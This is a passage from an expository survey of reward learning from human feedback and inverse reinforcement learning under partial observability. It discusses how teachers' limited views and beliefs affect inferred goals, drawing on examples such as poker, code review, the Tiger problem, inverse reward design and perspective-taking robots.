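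In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, the rival explanations differ in what a person believes. Alice, playing poker against Bob, has a full house and can lose only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She calls his bet instead of folding. If she wants money, calling makes sense because Bob is unlikely to have been dealt that pair. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, calling makes sense because his confidence has convinced her that he has it.

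The same problem arises with the toys. Suppose the teacher rates a clear floor at 8 after a quiet tidy and at 0 after a crash, compared with leaving the toys out. These ratings fit the teacher from before, who values the box at 10 and the cupboard at −10, and who gives the box a probability of 0.9 after a quiet tidy and 0.5 after a crash. They also fit a teacher who likes broken toys, values the box at −10 and the cupboard at 10, and gives the cupboard those same probabilities. No number of further comparisons could distinguish the two teachers.

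Unknown beliefs still leave less freedom than an unknown planner. Each rating is an average of the two outcomes' values, so one outcome must be worth at least 8 and the other at most 0.

A weak assumption rules out the second teacher, who thinks a crash makes the cupboard less likely. Suppose the learner assumes that a crash makes the cupboard more likely, by some unknown amount, and that the noise itself doesn't matter to the teacher. The rating fell as the cupboard became more likely, so the box must be worth more than the cupboard. The box is therefore worth at least 8 and the cupboard at most 0. These bounds don't give either exact value, but they show that the learner should use the box whenever it can and that the cupboard is no better than leaving the toys out.

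Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative. Such assumptions concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and no amount of observation can supply them. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. Methods that infer a person's beliefs and goals together from their actions also depend on them.

Another normative assumption is that people believe what they plainly see. To find out Alice's goal, someone could watch her play when she knows Bob's hand. Similarly, a teacher could rate some attempts with the box and the cupboard open. If those ratings are 10 and −10, the learner has both values and can work out from a rating of 8 for a clear floor that the teacher's trust is 0.9.

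Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person's decision process. If Alice were a program that estimated her chances from the cards and not from Bob's manner, that would suggest she wanted money. But the learner would have to know what each variable in the program stood for, and this is much harder to work out for a brain.

### Features in place of trajectories

Lang and Forré begin with a learner that knows the teacher's beliefs, but they simplify those beliefs. Their teacher thinks about features, which are high-level properties that affect a trajectory's value, such as whether a piece of code has a security flaw. This teacher needs one belief per feature instead of a probability for every possible trajectory.

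The model has two main parts. The ontology gives the true strength of each feature in each trajectory. The feature belief function gives the strength that the teacher believes each feature has after seeing an observation. The teacher applies the same values to both:

return of s = sum over features of (true strength in s) × (value of the feature)

rating of o = sum over features of (believed strength given o) × (value of the feature)

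The learner knows both sets of strengths but not the values. It solves the second equation for the values, then puts them into the first. For simplicity, Lang and Forré assume in their main results that the learner receives the ratings themselves instead of choices between observations. What it still cannot determine is

ambiguity = Λ(ker ℰ ∩ V)

V is the set of feature values that the learner considers possible. As before, the kernel contains the changes that leave every rating the same, and Λ converts such a change into its effect on the true returns. The formula for beliefs about whole trajectories is a special case. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ambiguity is zero.

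One of the paper's examples is a person reviewing code. In a simplified version, suppose the reviewer values validity at 4, simplicity at 1 and a vulnerability at −10.

| Code | True features | Features the reviewer believes it has | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid, simple | Valid, simple | 5 |
| B | Valid, vulnerable | Valid | 4 |
| C | Valid, vulnerable | Valid, vulnerable | −6 |

If the reviewer rates only A and B, the learner can work out that validity is worth 4 and simplicity 1. It learns nothing about vulnerabilities because the reviewer never believed there was one, so even an objective that rewards them would fit the feedback perfectly. If the reviewer also rates C, the learner can work out that a vulnerability is worth −10 and correct the reviewer's rating of B from 4 to −6.

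By Theorem 2.11, a model is complete if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the teacher's believed features after various observations. Here the true features of B are the same as the believed features of C. The model is therefore complete even if the reviewer misses many vulnerabilities, as long as they sometimes notice one.

This is a much weaker requirement than a reviewer who never misses anything, but it is still hard to meet, because the learner has to know that the reviewer caught the flaw in C and missed the one in B. A learner that thought the reviewer had caught both would have ratings of 4 and −6 for code with identical features. If it averaged them, it would value vulnerable code at −1 instead of −6.

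### A richer model can stand in for the true one

Nobody has a list of the features that a real teacher uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model could replace the true one. They give two conditions. First, the substitute must cover the true model, meaning that whatever the teacher's values are, some set of values in the substitute reproduces both the true returns and the teacher's ratings. Second, the substitute must be complete. If both conditions hold, any values in the substitute that reproduce the ratings also give the correct returns, so the learner never has to identify the teacher's own features.

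Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. Adding features makes it easier to cover the true model, but it can also introduce ambiguity. A covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

A covering model helps a learner that doesn't know which concepts the teacher uses, but not one that is unsure how strongly the teacher believes something, if the answer would change the inferred returns. When the crash was only a weak clue, the learner would infer from the same two ratings that the cupboard's value was −10 or −1, depending on whether it took trust to have fallen to 0.85 or 0.80. A model that covered both possibilities could reproduce those ratings with two different sets of returns, so it would not be complete.

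### The hand and the button

Lang and Forré's worked example is a simplified version of the robot hand. A hand and a button are on a two-by-two grid. The hand starts diagonally opposite the button and takes three actions, each either a move in one of four directions or a press. A move into a wall has no effect. Each press with the hand on the button is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. The teacher watches from below, so they can see which column the hand is in and when it presses, but not which row it is in.

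The teacher doesn't care which way round the scene is, only whether the hand is on the button, next to it or diagonal to it. The values of pressing in these three positions are a, b and c, respectively. The learner knows that only pressing can have value, but not which position the teacher wants. The teacher gives equal probability to every trajectory that fits what they saw, which gives the following ratings.

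| What the teacher sees | Where the teacher thinks the hand presses | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Three presses | Diagonal, for certain | 3c = 0 |
| No visible movement, then two presses | Next to the button (1/3) or diagonal (2/3) | 2(b/3 + 2c/3) = 0 |
| Hand enters the button's column, no visible movement, then one press | On the button (1/3) or next to it (2/3) | a/3 + 2b/3 = 1/3 |

In the second row, the hand may have moved vertically, which the teacher can't see, or bumped into one of two walls. Only the vertical move brings it next to the button, so the probability is one third. The third row works the same way. The first rating gives c = 0, the second then gives b = 0, and the third gives a = 1. The learner has worked out that the teacher wants the hand on the button, although this teacher is never certain that a press has hit it.

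Suppose the learner doesn't know that the teacher thinks in terms of three positions. It can use a richer model that distinguishes all 16 arrangements of hand and button, and assume that rotating or reflecting the scene never changes the reward. This model covers the teacher's and is complete, so it gives the same answer.

The symmetry assumption is essential. Without it, pressing directly above the button might be worth 5 and pressing directly below it −5. The teacher always considers the two equally likely, so their values cancel out in every rating. A learner that adopted these values would rather press above the button than on it. The richer model also uses the same beliefs as the teacher, so the example doesn't show how to manage without knowing those beliefs, only how to manage without the teacher's concepts.

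### Building the substitute from a foundation model

Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as the substitute. Its internal activations, a long list of numbers computed for each input, would replace the features. The learner would feed the model what the teacher saw and fit one weight per activation to predict the teacher's ratings. The learner would then feed it the full trajectory and apply the same weights to those activations to get the return.

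This could work if a linear map exists from the activations to the teacher's own features. Some interpretability research gives reason to hope that one does. For example, sparse autoencoders translate a model's activations into features people can understand, which is close to what Lang and Forré need. The theory requires only that the map exists, so nobody would have to find it for a particular teacher.

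The hard part, which they call the most speculative, is making the activations match what the teacher believed. A capable model reading code B would notice the vulnerability that the reviewer missed. One suggestion is to prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator. But a model that imitates people in its answers may not imitate them internally, and earlier studies found that activations can reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. Another suggestion is to use a version of the model from partway through training, in the hope that it misses the same things as the reviewer.

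When information is missing from the observation altogether, so that greater ability doesn't help, the simplest suggestion is for the learner to use the same model for both steps. This is ordinary RLHF, except that during reward training the model reads only what the teacher saw. Lang and Forré argue that if the teacher and the model lack the same information, their beliefs should match. This seems too optimistic, because both could see the same clear floor and still trust the robot to different degrees.

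Using choices instead of ratings adds another problem, because choices determine the ratings only up to a constant. This is normally harmless, but the total strength of a model's activations varies between inputs, so a constant error in the ratings can become an uneven error in the returns.

Lang and Forré's paper is purely theoretical, but they propose experiments that would start with simulated teachers whose beliefs are known, vary how much those teachers see, and compare the method with naive RLHF. Researchers could also test the weakest assumption separately, by checking whether a model prompted to think like an evaluator has activations that match what evaluators believe.

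A later experiment supports the premise that beliefs affect feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports that priming people with information about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. These beliefs are about what the agent can do, not about hidden events. For example, someone might prefer that a car take a short road along a cliff if they think it drives perfectly, and a longer road inland if they don't. Still, the result suggests that researchers could deliberately change a teacher's trust and use the change as the learner used the crash. They would know whether trust had risen or fallen, but not by how much.

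### Errors that more comparisons do not remove

Zolnouri and Cayci work out how errors in the learner's estimates of a hidden state affect the learned reward. In their model, the teacher's choices follow the correct probabilities for the hidden states, and only the learner's probabilities are wrong.

The learner starts with an imperfect model of how the hidden state changes and what signals it produces. It uses this model to update its beliefs after each signal, so an error at one step can carry over to the next. The learner uses these beliefs to estimate the features of each trajectory, then fits the reward to the teacher's choices using those features. If the beliefs are wrong, the learner attributes the teacher's choices to the wrong features.

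Part of Zolnouri and Cayci's bound comes from having a limited number of comparisons. This part shrinks with the square root of that number, so collecting 100 times as many comparisons makes it about ten times smaller. The rest depends on the average error in the learner's beliefs. With the settings they recommend, it is roughly proportional to the square root of the belief error, so halving it requires reducing the belief error to about a quarter.

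They tested this part of the theory in a simulation with 20 hidden states, between 10 and 50,000 comparisons, and several fixed levels of belief error. Over 100 trials at each setting, the median error in the reward fell as comparisons accumulated, and it was generally larger when the beliefs were less accurate. All the median errors were below the bound. The example of the weak clue shows that some error can remain, although an upper bound can't prove that any must.

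The guarantee that belief errors don't build up over time requires the hidden state to depend little enough on its past, and the signals to be similar enough across states, for old errors to fade. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that this condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments. A cupboard full of broken toys is one such environment, because the toys stay where they are and stay broken.

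Part of the analysis should also apply to a teacher with mistaken beliefs. The step from belief error to reward error works for any estimate of known accuracy, so the teacher's choices could follow those mistaken beliefs, as long as the learner estimated them accurately enough. But Zolnouri and Cayci derive that accuracy by assuming that the learner and the teacher both update by Bayes' rule, and people may not. For a human teacher, researchers would have to establish the accuracy separately, for instance by asking teachers what they think happened and comparing their answers with the learner's estimates.

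## How can a goal be inferred from the actions of someone with a limited view?

When a learner cannot ask a demonstrator what they believed, it can sometimes use a record of what they saw at each step to calculate what a reasonable person would have believed at that point. It can then look for rewards under which the demonstrator's actions make sense given those beliefs.

### Listening for the tiger

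Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, developed this approach for an expert who acts optimally in a POMDP. In Tiger, one of their test problems, the expert stands in front of two doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, gives a penalty of 100. The expert can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger's growl from the correct side 85% of the time.

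The expert starts with a 50% probability that the tiger is behind each door. A growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 85%, and a second raises it to 97%. Opening the right-hand door after one growl would lose 6.5 points on average, but opening it after two would gain 6.7. The best policy is to keep listening until the expert has heard two more growls from one side than from the other.

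The learner can repeat this calculation with the standard rule for updating beliefs in a POMDP:

new belief in s′ = O(s′, a, z) × (sum over all s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)) / P(z | b, a)

Here b is the old belief, T is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and O is the probability of observing z on arriving in s′. Dividing by P, the overall probability of observing z, makes the probabilities in the new belief add up to 1.

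If a learner assumed that the expert knew where the tiger was, it would have trouble explaining why the expert listened, since listening loses a point and would give such an expert no new information. The learner might conclude that the expert values listening for its own sake.

The expert's uncertainty also helps the learner. An expert who knew where the tiger was would open the safe door immediately, whether the penalty for opening the tiger's door was 10 points or 1,000. An uncertain expert would open a door after one growl if the penalty were 10, but would need more than two growls if it were 1,000. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a similar result for people making separate yes-or-no decisions. The more uncertain the decisions are, the easier it is to see how a person weighs one type of mistake against the other. In Tiger, this advantage depends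 on the learner knowing what the expert heard.

### Finding rewards that fit

Apart from the rewards, Choi and Kim's learner knows everything about the environment, including how reliable the signals are and what the expert believed at the start. It may receive the expert's complete policy as a finite-state controller, a diagram in which each node specifies an action and each arrow shows which node follows a given observation. The controller for Tiger has five nodes, three for listening and two for opening a door. The learner may instead receive records of the expert's actions and observations, from which it reconstructs the expert's beliefs.

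If the learner has the expert's policy, it looks for rewards under which no other policy would do better. There are infinitely many other policies, so Choi and Kim propose three ways to choose which ones to check. The simplest is to check policies in which the expert deviates once, by taking a different action or moving to different nodes afterwards, and then returns to the original policy. In the Tiger problem, this gives 375 alternatives (5 nodes × 3 actions × 25 combinations of next nodes).

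A theorem about improving policies reduces the number of alternatives to 75, because the learner can create each combination of action and next nodes once and compare it with every existing node. Another theorem shows that, for actions the expert already uses, the learner only needs to change the next node after one observation at a time, which leaves 39 alternatives. The reduction is far larger in Heaven/Hell, a problem with 11 possible observations, where the number falls from 4.6 quadrillion to 3,260.

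These checks don't guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal, partly because the learner applies them only at beliefs the expert reaches. Many rewards also pass them, including a reward of zero for everything. Choi and Kim choose the reward that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by the largest total margin, with a penalty that favours giving rewards in few situations.

If the learner has only records of the expert's behaviour, it guesses a reward, calculates the best policy for that reward and compares the behaviour this policy produces with the records. It then adjusts the reward and tries again. The more reliable versions compare how often each feature of the task occurs, such as opening the wrong door, as well as the total value.

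The table shows how much the best policy for each learned reward earned under the true reward. The results from records use 2,000 recorded attempts and one of the more reliable versions, with a separate reward for each action in each state.

| Problem | What the expert cannot see | Expert's value | Value learned from policy | Value learned from records | Time, from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
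| Tiger | Which door hides the tiger | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 4 seconds |
| 1d Maze | Its position, except at the goal | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | Under 1 second |
| 5×5 Grid World | Its position, apart from nearby walls | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 21 seconds |
| Heaven/Hell | Which of two places is heaven, until it visits a priest | 8.64 | 8.64 | 8.64 | 14 minutes |
| Rock Sample | Which rocks are worth collecting | 21.11 | 7.69 | 19.05 | 4.5 hours |

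In Rock Sample, the reward learned from the expert's policy made that policy optimal, but it also made a much worse policy optimal. This happened even though the expert's beliefs were known exactly. Choi and Kim suggest that the cause was their rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

Inferred reward functions are judged by how well the resulting policies perform, because numerical closeness to the true rewards can be misleading. In the Tiger problem, a reward function that gives only 5.68 for the prize leads to the same policy as the true one. Another is slightly closer to the true one overall, but it gives the expert 3.05 for listening and leads to a worse policy.

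Performance in the same environment is a weak test of whether the learner has found the goal. In the grid problem, the true reward comes only at the goal, but the learned reward also includes small rewards for particular moves along the expert's route. If someone added a wall, those small rewards could favour a route that no longer made sense.

Computation is the other obstacle. Solving the intermediate POMDPs took 79% of the running time on average when the learner used records. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that always works. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem for IRL in general, in which the learner has to solve a decision problem again for each reward it considers. If each of d variables can take N values,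 there are N^d states.

Beliefs make this worse, because a belief about Rock Sample's 129 states consists of 128 independent numbers. Choi and Kim's solver considers only reachable beliefs, and 22 are reachable under the expert's policy. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) avoids part of the computation by using demonstrations that consist of states as the expert perceived them, because using the full history of observations would quickly become intractable.

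### When the record is incomplete

Real records often leave out what the expert saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records don't include blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that the doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time.

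Benac and colleagues instead assume the doctors are nearly always right and ask how much information would have to be missing for that to be true. Their method first fits one reward function to all the records. It then keeps that function fixed and adds the smallest adjustments to each patient's rewards that make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. Large adjustments suggest the records lack something important.

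The method was tested on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records. It produced larger adjustments when more information was missing, but hiding unimportant features had little effect. It does not recover the missing information, and it can't distinguish missing information from a real mistake because it assumes that the experts make very few mistakes.

Other methods relax different assumptions. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) gives a learner who has less information than the expert a specification of the task alongside the demonstrations. In tests, this let the learner perform about as well as the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers a learner that doesn't know how the expert's observations depend on the true state. In Tiger,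 such a learner wouldn't know that growls are right 85% of the time.

### Ignorance or dislike?

If the learner doesn't know what the person believed, it can try to infer their beliefs and goals together. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person goes to a doughnut shop even though another branch is slightly closer to where they started. They may dislike the closer branch or may not have known it was open.

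Suppose a visit to either branch is worth 10 to someone who likes both, and the extra walk to the farther one reduces that value by 2. Someone who dislikes the closer branch or thinks it is shut expects to get nothing from going there. Before watching, the learner gives a 10% chance that the person dislikes the closer branch and, separately, a 20% chance that they think it is shut. The parameter α measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If α is 1, seeing them walk to the farther branch changes the learner's probabilities as follows.

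| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of choosing the farther branch | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes both, knows the closer one is open | 72% | 12% | 23% |
| Likes both, thinks the closer one is shut | 18% | Almost 100% | 49% |
| Dislikes the closer one, knows it is open | 8% | Almost 100% | 22% |
| Dislikes the closer one, thinks it is shut | 2% | Almost 100% | 5% |

The probability of dislike rises from 10% to 27%, but ignorance is the most likely explanation. A learner that assumed the person knew both branches were open would put the probability of dislike at 48%.

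Seeing another choice can resolve the ambiguity if the learner knows what the person believes when making it. Suppose that the next day, the person sees that the closer branch is open. If they walk to the farther one again, the probability that they dislike the closer one rises to 76%. If they go to the closer one, that probability falls almost to zero.

Evans and colleagues do this calculation for many combinations of goals, beliefs and biases at once:

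P(θ | actions) is proportional to P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The symbol θ stands for a complete description of the person, including what they want, what they believed at the start, how reliably they choose and whether they are prone to temptation.

The model represents temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money is worth only $55 to them now. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but change their mind when the thirtieth day comes. Someone like this may set out for a vegetarian café but give in when they pass a doughnut shop.

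In one test, a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, reaching the café by a detour that avoided a doughnut shop. A model that accounts for temptation gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as a random error.

The joint method can consider several explanations at once, but the probabilities it gives them depend partly on what the learner assumed beforehand. If the learner in the doughnut example had initially assigned only a 2% chance to the person thinking the closer branch was shut, it would have put the probability of dislike at 45% instead of 27%. The learner has to make some assumption of this kind because behaviour alone cannot separate goals from beliefs. Evans and colleagues treat every value within fixed limits as equally likely at the start, which is simple but has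 no special justification.

The calculation also grows quickly if beliefs can change. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for inferring a person's goal and their whole history of beliefs together. The paper then simplifies the problem by assuming the person knows the true state of the world at every step.

### Wrong beliefs about how actions work

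Choi and Kim's expert may be uncertain but is never wrong about how the world works. A real parent might force toys into a cupboard, wrongly believing they will fit. A learner that assumed the parent knew they wouldn't fit would conclude that the parent doesn't mind broken toys.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), the learner deals with mistakes like this by first watching people pursue goals it already knows. It looks for beliefs about the effects of actions that would make a person's behaviour nearly optimal, then uses those beliefs to infer the person's goal in new tasks.

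A single known goal isn't enough to infer what a person thinks their actions do. If the person always tries to reach the same place, the learner can explain all their behavior by supposing the person thinks every action leads there. Tasks with different goals rule out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also sometimes assume that a person expects each action to have an effect that some real action could have.

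One experiment tested the method on a simulated user who moved around a 7 × 7 grid with the controls mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move the user down. Ordinary IRL did not learn the user's rewards, because it assumed that the user knew what the buttons did. When the learner first worked out the user's beliefs from known tasks, it learned accurate rewards. Trying to learn rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

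Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order so that practice would not favour either condition. The assistance used earlier players' unassisted rounds to estimate how people thought the controls worked. Whenever the player pressed a button, it inferred where they expected the craft to go and chose the action that would best move the craft there.

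With assistance, players landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), with p < 0.0001 for both. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also took 84 actions per minute, up from 18, which helped them keep the craft steady.

Without assistance, players' actions best fit a belief that the game was slower and its forces weaker than they really were, as if players had underestimated gravity. But the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The study therefore provides good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that it had identified the players' beliefs. The researchers used only simulations to test whether the method could learn unknown rewards.

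### Working out how far someone can see

A person's path can also reveal how much they could see. Someone who swerves only at the last moment may not have noticed the obstacle earlier. In *Understanding and Imitating Human-Robot Motion with Restricted Visual Fields*, Bhatt, Zhen and colleagues (2024) simulated a vehicle that steered towards a goal and away from any obstacles it detected. Its field of view was a cone with limited range, and it sometimes missed obstacles inside that cone. For each setting, the researchers generated 500 paths and looked for the values that made them most likely.

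| True range | Estimated range | True angle of view | Estimated angle of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 23.1 | 30° | 30° |
| 55 | 57.0 | 22.5° | 23° |
| 70 | 71.1 | 15° | 15.3° |
| 99 | 100 | 45° | 47.3° |

They also estimated the probability of detecting an obstacle in view. For true probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the estimates were 22%, 44%, 61% and 83%. Almost all the estimates were slightly too high. If they were much too high, a learner would think that people had seen obstacles they had missed, and might wrongly infer that those people didn't care about the obstacles.

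These results are accurate partly because Bhatt and colleagues estimated each unknown with the others given. When the learner estimated the range and angle, it was given the detection probability and the exact steering rule. Without the steering rule, a swerve 50 units from an obstacle could mean either that the vehicle can't see any farther or that it saw the obstacle earlier and didn't react until then.

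The researchers also asked eight people to steer through a field of fixed and moving obstacles in a computer game. The players could always see the goal, but they could see the rest of the field only within a cone-shaped area, which they turned with the mouse. A model trained on their paths learned to copy how they moved and where they looked. The players spent 1.46% of the time within 20 units of an obstacle, compared with 4.64% for the model. When the researchers made the model's view turn at a constant speed instead of using what it had learned about where to look, its figure rose to 9.06%.

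This suggests that copying where people look makes a robot safer, although each of the two figures for the model comes from only 20 paths. The study did not test whether a learner can work out what people see, because the researchers set the field of view. The model also learned a policy rather than a goal. It can imitate how people avoid obstacles without representing how much delay they would accept to avoid a collision. *BEAC* (2025), which imitates how demonstrators explore for and move an object that is out of sight, also learns a policy.

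### A written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also an action by someone with a limited view, because the designer has only certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect the robot to encounter lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize crossing it. A robot that follows her reward function literally may drive into the lava.

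The robot could instead treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to e^(β × V)

V is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward would produce in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot needs to know the environment to interpret what Alice did, just as it needs to know the demonstrator's observations in Tiger. If the environment has no lava, the value of lava doesn't affect behaviour, so the robot learns nothing about lava from the zero that Alice wrote.

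Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually impractical, because the robot would have to plan for every reward Alice could have written. One approximation turns the problem back into ordinary IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in Alice's environment under her written reward, then treats that behaviour as a set of demonstrations. It uses more demonstrations the better it thinks Alice is at writing rewards.

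Uncertainty about lava doesn't by itself make the robot avoid it. Suppose a route across lava saves 4 points, and the robot thinks lava is equally likely to add −10, 0 or 10 points. Compared with going round, crossing then scores −6, 4 or 14 points. The average is 4, so a robot that maximised the average would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, so it goes round the lava.

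They tested this in a simulated grid where 5% of the test environment was lava and the training environment had none. The robot avoided lava far better than one that took the reward literally. It still did so when it received only raw sensor readings with no label for lava, but the task was much harder when the written reward relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar types of ground. In another test, two sensors always agreed during training, but lava gave the same reading as the target on one of them. The robot went to a target that both sensors indicated.

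The method cannot tell a bad surprise from a good one, so the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The tests used simulated designers, and the model assumes designers' mistakes follow a simple pattern. The robot also has to know which environment the designer had in mind. If it wrongly thought Alice had considered lava, it would take her zero for lava as a sign that she didn't mind it.

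*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments. The learner then infers a single true reward from all of them. If one environment contains lava, the reward Alice writes for it provides evidence about lava, but she still has to think of including lava.

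## Do people allow for what their teacher cannot see?

Methods that infer a goal from someone's actions need a model of what that person could see. People often seem to take into account what someone could see and knew when they interpret that person's actions, without doing any mathematics. Psychologists call this perspective taking. If people do it reliably, a robot might be able to do it the same way. Teachers may also expect a robot to do it, and so not think to mention what they couldn't see.

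### A block the teacher cannot see

In *Perspective Taking* (2006), Berlin, Gray and colleagues showed 41 people demonstrations of four tasks with foam blocks. Twenty watched a teacher who sat opposite them, and the other 21 saw still images of the same demonstrations with no teacher in the scene.

In Task 1, the teacher put pegs into the holes of square blocks. A barrier hid one blue block from the teacher but not from the learner, and the teacher never filled its hole. The teacher did this twice, with the blocks in different places. A learner who ignored the barrier might conclude that the rule was "fill all but blue", while one who considered what the teacher could see could settle on a simpler rule, "fill all the holes".

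The other tasks tested perspective in a broader sense. In Task 2, some blocks seemed to belong to the teacher and others to the learner. The teacher marked only their own red and green blocks, but these also differed in shape from all the unmarked ones. So the rule could be about colour, if only the teacher's blocks counted, or about shape. In Tasks 3 and 4, the teacher built a row of building-like forms and the word "LiT", and learners had to make "the same thing". They could turn the figure round so that it faced them as it had faced the teacher, or copy it as it looked from their own side.

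| Task | Group | Took the teacher's perspective | Did not | Neither rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill the holes | Teacher present | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| | Teacher absent | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2. Mark the blocks | Teacher present | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| | Teacher absent | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| 3. Build the forms | Teacher present | 12 | 8 | – |
| | Teacher absent | 0 | 21 | – |
| 4. Build the word | Teacher present | 14 | 6 | – |
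| | Teacher absent | 0 | 21 | – |

The two groups differed significantly in every task (p < 0.001), but Task 1 is the only one in which the teacher couldn't see something. In that task, the number of people who chose "fill all but blue" fell from 12 to 1 with the teacher present, but only 6 people chose "fill all the holes". Most of the people who watched the teacher (13) chose neither rule, and they hardly agreed with each other. Some went by the number of blocks or by how the blocks were arranged.

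The groups also answered in different ways. People who had watched the teacher did the task themselves with new blocks, while the others picked the best match from a set of images. Doing the task leaves more room for unusual rules, which may explain some of the 13. The experiment also varied whether there was a teacher, not what the teacher could see. A better comparison would keep the teacher and move the barrier, so that some learners saw the teacher leave the blue block empty even though the teacher could see it.

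### A robot with a second set of beliefs

The same research group built perspective taking into Leonardo, a humanoid robot. As Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues (2006) explain in *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations*, the robot keeps two sets of beliefs about the objects around it. One comes from everything the robot observes. The other comes only from what the person could have observed:

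O′ = {P(o) : o is in O and V(o) = 1}

O is the robot's full set of observations. V(o) is 1 if the person can see the object and 0 otherwise, and P converts the object's position to the person's point of view. The robot counts an object as visible if it lies inside a cone in front of the person and no known barrier is in the way.

Both sets of beliefs include a memory. Suppose the person sees that a button is on, and the button then goes behind a barrier and turns off. The robot changes its own belief to "off" but still attributes "on" to the person, who hasn't seen the change. The robot can therefore represent a person's false beliefs as well as gaps in their knowledge.

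Leonardo also learns each task twice, once from each set of beliefs. It compares the beliefs at the start and end of a demonstration and looks for goals that would explain the changes. In one example, a person wanted to teach it to turn on all four buttons but could see only two, because barriers hid the others. After two demonstrations, "turn on every button" fitted everything the person could see. The robot could see that the hidden buttons were still off, so from its own view the best explanation was "turn on the buttons we can both see". It pointed to a hidden button with a questioning look. The person took down the barrier and confirmed that the hidden buttons were part of the task. If the person had said no, the robot would have adopted the explanation from its own view.

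Berlin and colleagues used the four block tasks to test a simpler version, in which the robot always adopted the explanation from the teacher's view and asked no questions. In Task 1, every hole the teacher could see ended up filled, so "fill all the holes" fitted both demonstrations. Without perspective taking, the empty blue block ruled that explanation out, and the robot learned "fill all but blue". In all four tasks, the robot with perspective taking learned the rule most common among people who had watched the teacher, and without it, the robot learned the rule most common among people who had seen only images.

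This match shows that a simple filter is enough to switch a learner from one rule to the other, but not that the robot's reasoning resembles a person's. In Task 1, only 6 of 20 people chose even the most common rule when the teacher was present. The robot could not have matched many of the others, because it could not represent rules about number or arrangement. The researchers had also extended the kinds of rule it could consider to suit these tasks, and they decided when it should take the teacher's perspective. The test took place in a simulator, where a person moved virtual blocks with a mouse and the robot treated the virtual camera's view as the teacher's.

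Berlin's *Understanding the Embodied Teacher* (2008) treats the teacher's view as a useful cue, because teachers implicitly emphasise the objects they can see. Ruling out objects that a person cannot see can also settle which one they are asking for. *Solving Ambiguities with Perspective Taking* (Ros, Sisbot and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a person who says "give me the ball" to a robot that can see two balls. The robot renders the scene from the person's position, works out how much of each ball is visible, and rules out any that are too well hidden. If two balls remain, it asks about a difference between them, such as their colour or whether they are to the person's left or right. The system worked in six simulated scenarios, and in two of them on a real robot.

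This filter can fail if the person remembers something that is now out of sight. Someone might ask for the ball they put behind a box a minute ago, and a robot that considered only what that person can see now would bring the wrong one. Leonardo could avoid this mistake because its second set of beliefs includes what the person saw earlier.

### Working out what a walker wanted

Baker and colleagues tested more directly whether people consider what someone can see when inferring what that person wants. They showed 16 people an animation of the student's detour in the food-truck story. The participants judged that the student wanted Mexican food most, although there was no Mexican truck in the scene, and that the student had probably expected to find one there.

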